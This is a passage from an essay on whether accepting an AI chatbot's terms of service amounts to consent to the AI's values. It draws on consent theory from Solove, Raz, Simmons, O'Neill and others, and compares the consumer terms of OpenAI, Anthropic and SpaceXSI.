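Defenders of form contracts reply that ordinary commerce depends on enforcing agreements that nobody reads. Solove quotes the contract theorist Brian Bix, who concedes that consent is "absent in the vast majority of the contracts we enter into these days". Bix still wants courts to enforce those contracts, because businesses need predictability, which they would lose if customers could challenge too many transactions for lack of consent. Levinson and Pozen, in *Disconsents*, argue that US law in general has come to rely more on consent even as doubts about it have grown, so a rule that voided every doubtful consent would disrupt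 far more than websites' terms.

Bix's reply therefore defends only the claim that the terms legally bind the user, not that she has morally consented. Solove grants that there may be practical reasons to enforce the terms, but he objects to calling the result consent, because the word gives companies a legitimacy they haven't earned. His own proposal partly addresses the commercial worry. Companies could keep using click-through terms, but they could never be sure how much they were permitted to do. Solove sees that uncertainty as an advantage because it would make companies careful with data, though anyone who shares Bix's concern for predictability will see it as a drawback.

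### From personal data to an AI's values

Solove limits his arguments to privacy because consent differs between settings, but some of the criticism applies at least as well to an AI's values. A user who hasn't read the terms probably hasn't read the behaviour document either, and she may not have been asked to accept it when she signed up.

The transparency paradox also applies here. A provider could say that its assistant is balanced on politics. Anyone could read that, but it leaves open whether balance means giving each side equal space or following the weight of the evidence, and people who argue about AI and politics disagree about this. A document that settled hundreds of such cases would be too long for most users to read. Users also can't rely on anything as old or as well developed as medical licensing.

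Scale is less of a problem with chatbots, because a few chatbots are easier to keep track of than a hundred websites. But other businesses build models such as Claude into their own services, so people may deal with more AIs than they realise.

Small harms from an AI's values can add up to serious ones. A slight slant in one answer about immigration does little harm, but the same slant in every answer, repeated to millions of people for years, might shift an election, and no user could weigh that when she signed up. Susser, in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, notes that decisions about data often involve a social interest more than an individual one, and that individuals should not make them in such cases. If the same is true of a chatbot's political slant, even perfectly informed users couldn't authorise it by accepting terms, because much of the effect would fall on other people.

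Solove's remedy applies less well to an AI's values than his criticism does. His ban on trickery and his test of reasonable expectations would address a chatbot that secretly promoted its owner's products. But he also wants the law to ensure that what people consent to is good for them. Regulators can usually agree that leaking medical records is bad for patients, but they would not agree on how an assistant should discuss abortion. A regulator who enforced Solove's requirement on that topic would be making the contested value choice in the provider's place.

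His warning about cookie banners is also relevant to a provider that asked users outright to accept its right to choose the AI's values. Their answers would be some evidence of consent if they thought about the question first. If most clicked just to dismiss it, the provider would have a clearer record of acceptance but little more consent than before.

### What users learn from using the assistant

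The comparison with data is imperfect, because a website's visitors can't see where their data goes, whereas a chatbot's users see its answers. This difference may matter. Calo argues that it is too early to give up on notice, because regulators have mostly tried words and symbols, and people also learn from the experience of using a product. He calls this kind of warning "visceral" notice. For example, lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed making otherwise silent camera phones click, so that people nearby would know somebody was taking a photo. Rumble strips can warn drivers about a narrowing road as well as another sign would. Calo adds that people don't necessarily tune out repeated experiences as they do repeated messages.

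Solove doubts that this would work well for privacy, where the consequences are much more abstract than the cancer and death in graphic warnings on cigarette packets. But an assistant's refusal is concrete. Someone who asks for a roast and gets a polite apology has learned about one of the provider's value choices without opening any document, even though the refusal, unlike the camera's click, wasn't meant as a notice.

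Users notice a value choice most easily when they can compare the answer with what they asked for. They can tell when an assistant refuses, lectures them about tobacco before writing the business plan, or won't say which candidate is better. They pick up its tone within minutes. After a few weeks of ordinary use, most people will know many of the choices that affect their own requests. But a refusal may show only that there is a limit, without revealing the reason for it or whether the rule came from the AI's developer or from another business that built the AI into its product.

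Omissions are much harder to notice. Suppose a tenant asks about rent control and gets four clear paragraphs that leave out the best argument on one side. She asked because she didn't know the argument, so she can't tell that it's missing. A consistent lean is just as hard to notice, because any one answer may look fair. The pattern appears only over many questions, or when someone puts the same questions to several assistants, which a researcher might do but hardly any user will.

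Other choices stay hidden because they concern situations the user never encounters. A provider has to decide how its assistant should treat a person who talks about suicide, and whose instructions it should follow when a business and its customer want different things. Someone who uses the assistant for recipes could go years without seeing either rule applied.

Experience can also mislead. Calo describes an experiment in which Carnegie Mellon researchers asked people personal questions in an online survey. One version had bright colours, an emoticon devil and the heading "How BAD R U???", while another had subdued colours and an official-looking seal. People answered more honestly in the casual version, although its design gave them no more reason to trust whoever was collecting the answers. A chatbot's warmth may lower people's guard in the same way. Because flattery can feel like good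 service, they may not notice that the provider has put pleasing them ahead of telling them they are wrong.

Providers could make more of these choices visible. One of Calo's techniques is to show each customer how a company's practices affect her in particular. An assistant could mark the answers that a content rule shaped, or offer a second version that weighed the arguments differently. That might help the tenant who asked about rent control, but only if the provider recognised that it had made a choice there and was willing to reveal it.

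Users can notice a value choice without consenting to it. They mostly learn how an assistant behaves after accepting the terms, so what they learn can inform a later decision but not the original click. A subscriber who renews after six months of the same refusals, when she could easily switch, has accepted those refusals more knowingly than anyone who ticked a box on the first day. But her renewal doesn't cover the missing argument about rent control, because she doesn't know the assistant left it out.

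## The view that even valid agreement is not endorsement

Suppose a librarian reads and understands a chatbot provider's terms of service, usage policy and behaviour document. Nobody is making her use the chatbot, and she has tried two rivals. She ticks "I agree". Most of Solove's objections to online consent hardly apply to her, so we can assume that the terms bind her and that she has morally consented to them. But she also thinks an AI should raise the ethics of selling tobacco before it writes a cigarette company's business plan, which this chatbot doesn't do, and she doubts that private companies should settle such questions at all.

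People who separate agreement from endorsement see nothing inconsistent in her position. She has given the provider permission, but in their view a person can permit something without approving of it or believing that the other side ought to have the power to do it. Philosophers developed the arguments for this view while writing about promises, medicine and government, so each argument needs some adjustment before it applies to chatbots.

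### Consent as a power to change duties

Consent changes people's duties only when the person giving it knows that she is changing them. Some other acts change duties without this knowledge. A driver who dents a parked car owes its owner money, even though she never meant to take on a debt. Philosophers call the ability to change duties knowingly, as consent does, a normative power, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of it. A set of study notes, *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, quotes his definition of consent from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under that definition, the person must believe that her behaviour will change someone else's rights or duties, that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it that way.

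A person can consent to something without liking it. One of Raz's examples is a commanding officer who consents to another officer giving duties to his soldiers, which he could do while thinking the other officer's plans are poor. In another, a posted notice requires everyone who enters a park to abide by certain rules. Visitors enter to enjoy themselves, not to take on obligations, but on Raz's account they consent as long as they believe that entering places them under those obligations.

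The park example is similar to a sign-in wrap, and Raz's account favors providers here. Someone who only wants to reach the chatbot can give real consent by continuing past a notice that begins "By continuing, you agree", provided that she saw the notice and believed it. Her decision to continue still reveals very little about her opinion of the rules, just as a sunbather who walks past a sign banning ball games may think the ban is absurd.

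In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the political philosopher A. John Simmons traces many mistakes about consent to two meanings of the word. Consent can mean an attitude of approval, which does not by itself change a person's rights or duties. It can also mean an act that can create obligations, and someone who performs that act may be bound "regardless of how he feels about what he has consented to".

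John Rawls argued that consent to clearly unjust institutions is not binding, because such institutions are a kind of extortion. Simmons replies that an institution can treat some people unjustly without pressuring others, who can then freely consent to it. In his view, a promise to an unscrupulous man still binds, unless it is a promise to help him do wrong. If Simmons is right, people can bind themselves to arrangements they consider unjust, so the fact that they are bound is no evidence that they approve of them.

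Treating consent as a normative power also makes it unclear what the librarian's tick could do for the provider. Simmons defines consent as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, similarly calls consent valid when it releases somebody from a duty. The librarian could release the provider from some duties. Without her permission, the company shouldn't take her money or read her messages, and perhaps its chatbot shouldn't insult her, which is why it matters that a user asked for a roast. But it is hard to find a duty about tobacco that the company owed her. Either it was already free to build an AI that writes the business plan without comment, or such choices belong to the public and she had no power to release the company from its duty.

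The provider could answer this with an argument from Raz. He criticised Simmons for tying consent to actions, since people can also consent to someone's holding a position, as members of a society might consent to someone's becoming its chair. The librarian could in principle consent to the provider's holding the position of deciding how its AI behaves. But someone would have to ask her, and even if she said yes, she could still think that no company should hold such a position. She might agree because the chatbot is good and she sees no prospect of a better arrangement.

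So the claim that she accepts the provider's right can mean two things. She may have granted the provider a right as far as she is concerned, which consent can do. Or she may believe that the provider is entitled to decide, which is a belief consent doesn't produce. Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, makes a similar point about respect for law, which he defines as the belief that one ought to obey because the law is the law of one's own country. He argues that this respect grows out of a sense of belonging, as friendships do, and does not derive from consent. A user might come to trust a provider in roughly that way after years of good answers. She would then accept its right to decide in a sense that matters for sociological legitimacy, though her earlier agreement to the terms would have contributed little to that acceptance.

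### How far her consent extends

The librarian read the behaviour document, but she may not have consented to everything the AI does in line with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry describes a person as consenting to an action "under a certain description". O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, explains that consent, like hope or belief, takes a proposition as its object, and that having such an attitude towards one proposition doesn't automatically mean having it towards another. A man can hope to meet the new head of his department without hoping to meet his former wife, if he doesn't know that she is the new head.

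Consenting to something doesn't automatically mean consenting to its consequences. In one of O'Neill's examples, a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news. In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill discusses another example from the scandal at Alder Hey, an English hospital, where some parents had consented to the removal of tissue and objected when they learned that the hospital had removed organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic, even though organs are made of tissue.

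Suppose the behaviour document has a principle that the AI should help legal businesses without moralising. The librarian accepted that principle with cigarette companies in mind. The principle also implies that the AI will help someone plan a vape shop next door to her library, which she had not considered. By O'Neill's reasoning, she has consented to the principle but not to the help with the vape shop. Careful reading can't solve this problem, because a general rule has more consequences than any reader or drafter could list.

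O'Neill accepts that this argument implies people consent to rather little, but that conclusion may be too restrictive. Barnett's rowing-club member agreed to follow rules she hadn't read, and most people would think the club entitled to insist that she store her oars blade-up. If she consented only to the exact proposition she had in mind, it is unclear how the club could appeal to her consent.

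In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) looks for the principle that settles such cases. The scope of someone's consent is the range of actions it permits. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* sets out the three answers the book compares. In Woodard's example, the owner of a summer home has invited a friend to stay, and the question is whether she may bring her dog. On one account, the answer depends on what the owner privately intended to allow. A second also requires the owner to have communicated that intention. Dougherty rejects both, partly because of cases in which the person consenting is mistaken. If the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, and the friend turns up with a Labrador, the owner's consent still covers the Labrador.

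Dougherty's own answer is that the scope of consent depends on evidence about how to interpret what the person said or did. Both sides must reasonably accept that evidence as relevant. It can include conventions, past dealings and the setting, as well as evidence that the person receiving consent had a duty to collect. The friend, for instance, could ask about the dog. How much she needs to find out depends on what is at stake.

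This account explains the rowing club example better than O'Neill's logic does, since everybody knows that a club's rules cover its equipment. An ordinary user's consent would also cover some of a chatbot's behaviour, including the familiar kinds of refusal. It is harder to show that it covers contested political choices. Ticking a box to accept terms of service is weak evidence that a user meant to authorise a particular way of discussing immigration, and a company that wanted to rely on her consent could ask her. With millions of users the stakes are high, so the duty to ask seems strong by Dougherty's standard.

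Woodard objects that the standard is very hard to apply. People who disagree about what someone consented to will usually also disagree about which evidence is reasonable, and in real life nobody can stipulate the right answer as a philosopher can in an example. A provider and a user would face this problem if they argued over whether ticking the box covered the AI's politics.

The dispute over scope matters mostly for the claim of moral consent. Scope is the range of things the provider may do, and permitting a wider range brings a user no closer to approval and may even take her further from it. Dougherty points out in his earlier article that it seems possible to consent to a surprise without grasping the basic nature of what will happen. A diner who tells a chef to serve whatever he likes has permitted him to serve octopus, but she can't have judged octopus to be a good idea, because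 she doesn't know it is coming. Similarly, accepting a clause that let a provider choose any values it liked would give the provider the broadest possible permission but be almost no evidence of endorsement.

O'Neill argues that longer and more specific forms won't make consent genuine. She proposes instead that patients get a limited amount of accurate information, easy ways to ask for more, and easy ways to withdraw. A chatbot with linked documents and a simple way to delete an account could come close to that standard, although deleting the account wouldn't undo a year of the AI's influence, just as withdrawing consent after surgery wouldn't undo the operation. The standard is meant to prevent deception and coercion. O'Neill observes that consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices just as much as critically reflective ones. A person can therefore give genuine consent without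 having asked herself whether what she is consenting to is right.

### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

The claim that users accept a provider's right to decide has a precedent in political philosophy. John Locke argued in the late seventeenth century that no government has authority over people who haven't consented to it, so he had to explain its authority over the many who had never been asked. In section 119 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he answered that anyone who has "possession, or enjoyment, of any part of the dominions" of a government gives tacit consent to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. This includes people who own land, lodge somewhere for a week or travel on the highway.

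Simmons sees that if merely living in a country is consent, as this answer holds, then every government has its residents' consent, including the tyrannies. Locke wouldn't have wanted that result, since he denied that people could bind themselves to an arbitrary ruler. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin concluded that in Locke's theory people must obey a government because it is good, not because they consented to it. Simmons disagrees. He imagines promising a friend half his yearly income and also promising to help him commit murder. Only the promise of money binds him, but it binds him because he made it. The harmlessness of the act only means that nothing prevents the promise from binding.

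A provider that counted every use of its chatbot as acceptance of the AI's values would face the same problem as Locke's account of tacit consent. It could reverse the AI's politics overnight and still claim its users' acceptance as long as they kept using it. The providers of two chatbots with opposite politics could each claim the acceptance of a hundred million people, some of whom use both. That might be tolerable if acceptance meant permission, because a person can permit incompatible things in different places, but it makes no sense if acceptance means endorsement.

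In his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume attacked the argument that people consent to a government by living in its territory. He asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to leave his country. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man who was carried onto a ship asleep freely consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, though he would drown if he jumped.

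The ship is a poor model of the librarian's position, since she chose to sign up and can leave. A closer comparison is a passenger who reads the conditions of carriage, buys a ticket and agrees to follow the captain's orders in an emergency. The captain gives a talk on politics at dinner every night. The passenger has consented to the voyage, and may even have known about the talks from the brochure. But buying a ticket doesn't show that he agrees with what the captain says, or that he thinks captains are the right people to give such talks.

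### Simmons's conditions, applied to a click

Simmons doesn't reject tacit consent altogether. In his example, a chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye". Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent. They are useful for testing a click too, because a sign-in wrap treats an act done for another purpose as agreement, and because even a user who ticks a box about terms says nothing about the AI's values.

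1. *The person must know that the situation calls for consent.* A box marked "I agree" meets this condition for the terms. A faint sentence at the bottom of a black screen doesn't meet it for anyone who failed to notice it. For the AI's values, neither screen meets it, since a request to accept terms of service doesn't make clear that the user's consent to those values is in question.
2. *There must be a reasonable period for objecting, and she must know how to object.* The user can take all week over the terms, and she knows that she can refuse by closing the page. She has no comparable way to accept the terms while objecting to how the AI handles tobacco. She could post a complaint online, but the provider hasn't told her that it would count as withholding consent.
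3. *She must know when the time for objecting ends.* For the terms it ends when she clicks. For the values there is no such moment, because the provider keeps revising them after she has signed up.
4. *Objecting must be reasonably easy.* The condition would fail if board members could object only by turning a perfect back handspring. Closing a browser tab is easy, so a click meets this condition as far as refusing the whole service goes.
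5. *Objecting must not have extremely harmful consequences.* Nervousness about speaking to the chairman doesn't matter, but the threat of dismissal and imprisonment would. Most people lose little by declining a chatbot. An employee who would lose her job is in a different position, closer to Raz's when he swore an oath during his national service because refusing meant a court-martial. He doesn't think the oath ever bound him.

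The librarian's tick therefore meets all five conditions for consent to the terms. As consent to the AI's values, it fails the conditions of awareness, opportunity and timing, but meets those of ease and safety, which the case of Hume's sleeping passenger falls far short of meeting. Theories of political consent usually fail because people would have to give up so much to leave. With chatbots, the larger problem is that nobody asked users whether they objected to the AI's values.

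A provider could respond that people's behaviour reveals their consent even if they never expressed it. Simmons says that some acts only "imply consent", and he distinguishes several ways they can do so. An act can show that someone would have consented if asked, as when a user urges her friends to switch to a chatbot because she likes its politics. It can also make refusing consent irrational, as when a man has just told everyone why only an idiot would refuse. Neither is an act of consent. The user's recommendation comes close to showing endorsement, but her acceptance of the terms adds nothing to that evidence.

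An act can also bind a person as if she had consented. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to anything. Simmons thinks such an obligation would come from fairness or from gratitude for benefits received. Raz doubts that fairness creates many obligations of this kind, because an act can't be unfair if it harms nobody and doesn't hinder any public good. Fairness might give a chatbot user a reason not to overload the service or cheat the company of its fee, but it is hard to see how it could require her to think that the company makes good decisions about abortion.

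Simmons also rejects the common belief that voting is consent, because the average voter doesn't intend to consent to anything. Beetham thinks the voter's motives don't matter, so accepting terms of service might help legitimize a provider's power in his sense without being consent in Simmons's.

Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, tries to defend tacit consent by defining it as the absence of active dissent, so staying in a country is not enough by itself. A provider could then point to the millions of users who have never complained about its AI's values. But O'Neill cautions that people may fail to protest because they haven't noticed or understood what is going on, have lowered their expectations, are cynical, or fear the consequences of dissent. A lack of complaints would therefore be some evidence of consent to a refusal that users see every day, but very little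 evidence of consent to a slant that hardly anyone can detect.

### Kessler and Slawson on private law-making

Lawyers have similarly asked who gave companies the right to write rules for so many people through standard forms. In *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943), Friedrich Kessler argued that freedom of contract made sense when two people with roughly equal bargaining power negotiated terms. Mass production replaced that negotiation with a printed form, and the weaker party often couldn't shop around because the company had a monopoly or all its competitors used the same clauses. Kessler argued that courts enforcing these forms in the name of freedom were letting large firms "legislate by contract", and he compared the result to a new feudal order.

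W. David Slawson made the democratic version of the argument in *Standard Form Contracts and Democratic Control of Lawmaking Power* (1971). He estimated that standard forms made up more than 99 per cent of all contracts. He argued that a contract is a kind of law because courts enforce it, and that people in a democracy make law either through their representatives or by agreeing with one another. A form that one side writes and the other merely receives is made in neither way. Slawson wanted courts to review such forms much as they review the rules of government agencies, and to uphold only terms they could trace to something with real authority, such as the customer's reasonable expectations.

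Slawson's complaint is weaker in the case of the librarian, who read the form and agreed to it, because the terms are now partly her own doing. But agreeing to obey rules is different from helping to make them. An immigrant who studies an autocracy's laws and moves there anyway has accepted those laws, perhaps for good reasons. His move doesn't make the country more democratic, and he may still believe it should hold elections.

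Neither Kessler nor Slawson was writing about AI. A behaviour document gives the user no orders, so the word "law" fits it less well than it fits a contract. But their concern is stronger in another respect, because a behaviour document takes effect without a court. A company that wants to enforce an arbitration clause may have to defend it in front of a judge, whereas an AI that declines a request has already carried out its provider's choice. Slawson's remedy depends on judges seeing the rule before it takes effect against someone, and here they usually wouldn't.

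Critics can also object that many private bodies make choices for large audiences without a vote. Newspapers choose their politics, for example, and few people think readers should elect the editor. Kessler's argument has force only where customers can't find different terms elsewhere. His comparison with feudal lords would look exaggerated if chatbots offered a real variety of values, but more apt if the main providers all settled on similar answers to contested questions.

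### Replies on behalf of the click

Defenders of the click can reply that the debate about Locke doesn't apply, because ticking a box is express consent, not tacit. Simmons agrees that express consent creates obligations. He objects that hardly any citizens have given it to their states, whereas a company that uses clickwrap has a record of every user who did. This reply succeeds as a defence of the terms, though it works less well for sign-in wraps. It doesn't extend to the AI's values, because the user expressly accepted only what the words beside the box referred to. Simmons also holds that tacit consent has the same force as express consent and differs only in how people give it, so a provider can't widen what its users agreed to by making their agreement more explicit.

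It is also much easier to leave a chatbot than a country. A dissatisfied user doesn't have to learn a language or find work abroad, though how hard it is to leave in practice is an empirical question. This answers Hume's objection for most users, and it gives more weight to a user's decision to stay after the chatbot has refused her something. But easy exit makes her permission freer without turning it into endorsement. The librarian may stay because the chatbot is excellent at cataloguing, and still think that its policy on tobacco is wrong and that somebody else should be setting it.

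The strongest objection is that even if nearly all of this is true, it doesn't matter, because a provider doesn't govern anyone. It runs its own product in conversations that users choose to start, and it needs only each user's permission to run it that way with them. The librarian gave that permission. The provider doesn't need her to change her opinions about tobacco or private companies, just as a restaurant doesn't need its customers to approve of the menu.

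Raz's work gives this reply some support. He points out that governments do many things without exercising authority, such as building roads, employing people and awarding contracts, and that none of these depend on anyone having a duty to obey. Similarly, a company that builds a cautious AI issues no commands, so it may not need the kind of right that the political arguments deny it. If so, people who defend click-through agreement would do better to drop the claims about authority and endorsement than to try to prove them.

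But Raz adds that the mechanisms for controlling governments developed mainly to check lawmaking and administration, and are poorly suited to supervising governments' economic power. Power that involves no commands can still need controlling. One user's consent also cannot bind people who never accepted the terms, however much the AI's answers affect them.

O'Neill argues that consent has a further limit, even among users. It is useless for choosing policies that have to be the same for everybody, such as drinking water standards, because no authority can adjust the water to each household's wishes. Users can override many of a chatbot's defaults for themselves, but the hard rules that nobody outside the company can change are much more like water standards. One user may want a rule to be stricter and another may want it gone, yet both tick the same box, so their consent can't be what makes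 the existing rule the right one.

A provider may still have some claim to set such rules, because consent is only one possible source of authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an instrumentalist theory, which bases an authority's legitimacy on how well it gets people to carry out duties they already had. Raz gives the example of safety regulations for dangerous tools. He ought to follow them because the experts who wrote them know more than he does, whether or not he ever agreed to anything. An AI company that employs chemists may likewise be a better judge than the librarian of which questions about poisons are dangerous to answer. On Raz's argument, this kind of authority varies by person and by subject. The company would have less of it over a toxicologist, and it has no comparable expertise to defer to on how to discuss abortion.

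## What AI providers' terms say about how the AI behaves

Even if the librarian had read the terms carefully, she would have learned very little about how the chatbot would behave. In the consumer terms of three large providers, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok), most clauses either restrict what users may do or disclaim responsibility for what the AI produces, and only a handful describe how the AI will act. OpenAI's terms took effect on 1 January 2026 and Anthropic's on 8 October 2025, though the Usage Policy that forms part of Anthropic's contract has a newer version, effective 12 November 2026. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) date from 27 October.

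### Rules for users

OpenAI's users may not pass off output as human work or use it to build competing models. Anthropic forbids people to rely on Claude when they buy or sell securities, and its Usage Policy covers uses ranging from bioweapons to fake reviews. Agreeing not to write fake reviews with Claude doesn't commit a user to anything about Claude's values.

Of all the clauses in the contracts, the rules against bypassing safeguards give the most support to the third claim, that a user accepts the provider's right to set the AI's values. Anthropic bars users from intentionally bypassing its products' restrictions or guardrails without permission, including by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. OpenAI forbids them to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". A user who accepts these terms has therefore promised not to circumvent some of the provider's decisions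 about how its AI behaves.

A promise not to bypass an AI's guardrails is still only weak support for the claim that users consent to its values. A tenant who promises not to pick the lock on the roof door has agreed to leave it locked, but she may still disagree with keeping tenants off the roof. The promise also covers only safeguards, which are one part of how an AI behaves. Someone who finds Claude's account of rent control too balanced can ask for a one-sided speech instead without bypassing a guardrail.

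Some rules govern an AI's conduct, but they put the duty on the provider's customer. Under Anthropic's policy, a business that builds a public-facing chatbot on Claude must tell people that they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Anyone who uses an AI agent must also make sure that the agent follows the policy. So a person chatting with a shop's assistant may benefit from a promise that the shop made to Anthropic about how the assistant behaves.

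### Disclaimers about what the AI produces

Users of ChatGPT "understand and agree" that it may give them "incomplete, incorrect, or offensive Output that does not represent OpenAI's views". SpaceXSI uses almost the same words and adds that outputs aren't meant to endorse anyone else's views either. Anthropic warns that outputs may be "inconsistent with Anthropic's views". The companies presumably want to stop people from treating an offensive answer as an official statement.

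These clauses make it harder to argue that accepting the terms means accepting the AI's values. Suppose ChatGPT gives a user a scornful answer about her religion. If accepting the terms means accepting OpenAI's values, the answer may be a poor guide to them. If it means accepting whatever ChatGPT tells her, she has accepted opinions that OpenAI itself may disown.

A defender could reply that the disclaimers are meant for mistakes. When ChatGPT writes the tobacco company's business plan without comment, it is doing what OpenAI intended, and OpenAI would hardly disown the result. That seems right, but the contract doesn't help a user tell an intended answer from a mistake, so she would have to look in the behaviour document.

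The terms also limit what a user can recover if an answer harms them. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide their services "as is". OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the preceding twelve months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap is the same, except that it counts only six months of payments. For a subscriber who has paid $20 a month for a year, the caps are $240 and $120. Both caps apply only as far as the law allows.

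### The few statements about how the AI will act

OpenAI tells users that it is constantly working to make its services "more accurate, reliable, safe, and beneficial". Anthropic describes itself as working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". These statements describe the companies' efforts and would not help a user predict how the AI will answer a particular request.

SpaceXSI's terms are more informative on one point, warning that Grok may reply with "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence" if users choose certain features or type something suggestive or coarse. The warning appears in the section on minimum age, shortly after the requirement that users aged 13 to 17 have a parent's permission. It describes a value choice, since a company could instead decide that its chatbot should stay polite with a rude user.

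Anthropic has decided differently, and its contract also shows this. Its Usage Policy forbids users to "engage in erotic chats" or to request depictions of sex acts. The rule is for users, but readers can guess from it that Claude isn't supposed to comply with such requests. Someone comparing the two contracts would therefore learn of a difference between the AIs without reading a behaviour document.

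A user who accepts SpaceXSI's terms after reading its warning can't complain that nobody told her how Grok may behave, but she hasn't necessarily approved of that behavior. Similarly, someone can buy a cinema ticket after reading a notice about strong language without judging that the script needed the swearing. The warning also covers only what Grok "may" do, so the user can't tell from it how far Grok will go.

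The warning doesn't cover everyone who uses Grok, because SpaceXSI's terms don't apply to Grok on the social network X. People who use it there accept X's terms instead.

### Six services compared

Three companies are a small sample, and providers' terms differ. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five providers, including DeepSeek and Google, and finds that they vary substantially in strictness. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reads the terms of six services as a consumer in the European Union would, and finds that they leave out much the same things.

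They chose two services from big technology companies (Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot), two from outside the United States (DeepSeek and the French company Mistral's Le Chat), and two from prominent newcomers (ChatGPT and Claude). They started from the links on each service's website and included a further document only if the terms clearly made it part of the contract. This left 21 documents, which they read as they stood on 6 November 2025.

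Four annotators worked in pairs, with each of the six possible pairs reviewing one service. For each service, they answered 59 questions on matters such as what the service does, who is liable for outputs and which country's law applies. They were told to record only what the terms stated, without interpreting it. When a pair's answers differed, an annotator with experience of legal terms reread the text with them and settled the answer.

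The annotators differed on 86 of the 354 answers (59 questions for each of six services), or roughly one in four, usually because one had recorded something the other hadn't. Only two of these discrepancies concerned Le Chat, whose terms were a single document, while 24 concerned Copilot, whose terms also cover other Microsoft products. The settled answers are probably more reliable than any one reader's would have been, but they still depend partly on the adjudicator's judgement.

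None of the six services had terms that clearly described its features. All the terms listed things that users mustn't enter or produce, but none indicated which tasks the service was suitable for. No provider gave assurances about accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying customers. Pandit and colleagues compare using these services to buying bread and finding that your toaster won't toast it because the bread is "unauthorised".

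OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* fit the finding on quality less well. They commit the company to providing its services "with reasonable skill and care" and to acting with professional diligence, and they contain no "as is" clause. These commitments cover quality but not values. A translator who promises skill and care hasn't told the client which of two defensible translations of a line she will choose. Whether an assistant should raise the ethics of tobacco is likewise a choice between defensible options.

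Pandit and colleagues' most relevant finding is that all six providers made users solely responsible for ensuring that both inputs and outputs met the providers' rules. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts. The finding doesn't quite match Anthropic's general consumer terms, which make users responsible for their inputs and for actions that Claude takes on their behalf, but deal with outputs through disclaimers and by requiring users to cover the company's losses. It matches OpenAI's terms exactly, because they make users responsible for "Content", which OpenAI defines as input and output together.

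Pandit and colleagues consider this unworkable. An answer depends on the model and on a "system prompt", instructions that the company adds to whatever the user types. Automatic filters may then block the answer. The user controls none of these and usually can't see them, so she can only reword her question if the answer is bad. The researchers cite X's response when people used Grok to produce child sexual abuse material: X insisted that only the users were responsible. They want providers to state in the contract how much control they have over outputs.

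A provider that claims the right to decide how its AI talks about immigration weakens that claim if it also makes the user solely responsible for each answer, because people usually expect whoever makes a decision to be accountable for it. The two positions may still be legally compatible, since people can agree to bear risks that somebody else controls. A provider might reply that a pen maker isn't responsible for what people write with its pens, but an AI, unlike a pen, generates the words.

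### Whether the behaviour documents are part of the contract

A contract can include a second document by naming it. OpenAI's Terms of Use include its Service Terms in this way, and the Service Terms prevail if the two conflict, according to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026). The Terms of Use also require users to follow the usage policies but never mention the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists more than thirty documents, including the company's UK tax strategy and a statement against modern slavery, but not the Model Spec.

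The position is clearer still in Europe, where OpenAI names the key documents that form part of the contract. They are the usage policies, the service terms, the sharing and publication policy, the service credit terms, and the brand guidelines, which include rules about displaying OpenAI's logo. The list does not include the document on how ChatGPT should answer users, so European users do not agree to that document by accepting the terms.

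Anthropic's contract is similar. Its Consumer Terms include the Usage Policy, which doesn't mention Claude's constitution. The companies seem to have left their behaviour documents out of the contracts because they wrote those documents to guide the AI.

Outside Europe, OpenAI's terms require users to comply with "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available to you", and SpaceXSI's terms have nearly the same wording. OpenAI has made its Model Spec available, so a lawyer could argue that the clause covers it. But the clause only obliges users to comply, and the Spec gives them nothing to comply with because its instructions are for the model.

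OpenAI's terms outside Europe also contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which the terms replace earlier agreements and, apart from any terms for particular services, form the whole agreement about the services. Companies use such clauses to stop customers from relying on promises made elsewhere. A user annoyed that ChatGPT lectured her about tobacco would struggle to base a breach of contract claim on the Spec.

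The clause also limits OpenAI. If the Spec is outside the agreement, OpenAI can rewrite it without breaking a promise to its customers, but it can't argue that they agreed to the Spec or contracted for the AI's values. SpaceXSI's terms go further and exclude anything its employees or representatives tell a user. If a Grok engineer assured a user that Grok always presents both sides, that assurance wouldn't be part of the contract, although consumer law might still treat a misleading public claim as deception.

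### The ban on cruelty towards Claude

One new rule seems to bring a contested question about AI into the contract. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, mostly clarified existing rules but also added one on abuse of the company's models. Since 12 November, users have agreed not to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This is the last of nine items in the Usage Policy under a heading about cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct. The others protect people from harms such as bullying and encouragement to self-harm, and one also covers cruelty to animals.

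According to the announcement, the rule is meant only for extreme cases in which people are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", a phrase CBS News also quotes in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, quotes the company's exceptions, which are ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and testing or research. For example, a programmer can swear at Claude for breaking his code, and a novelist can have it play a prisoner under torture.

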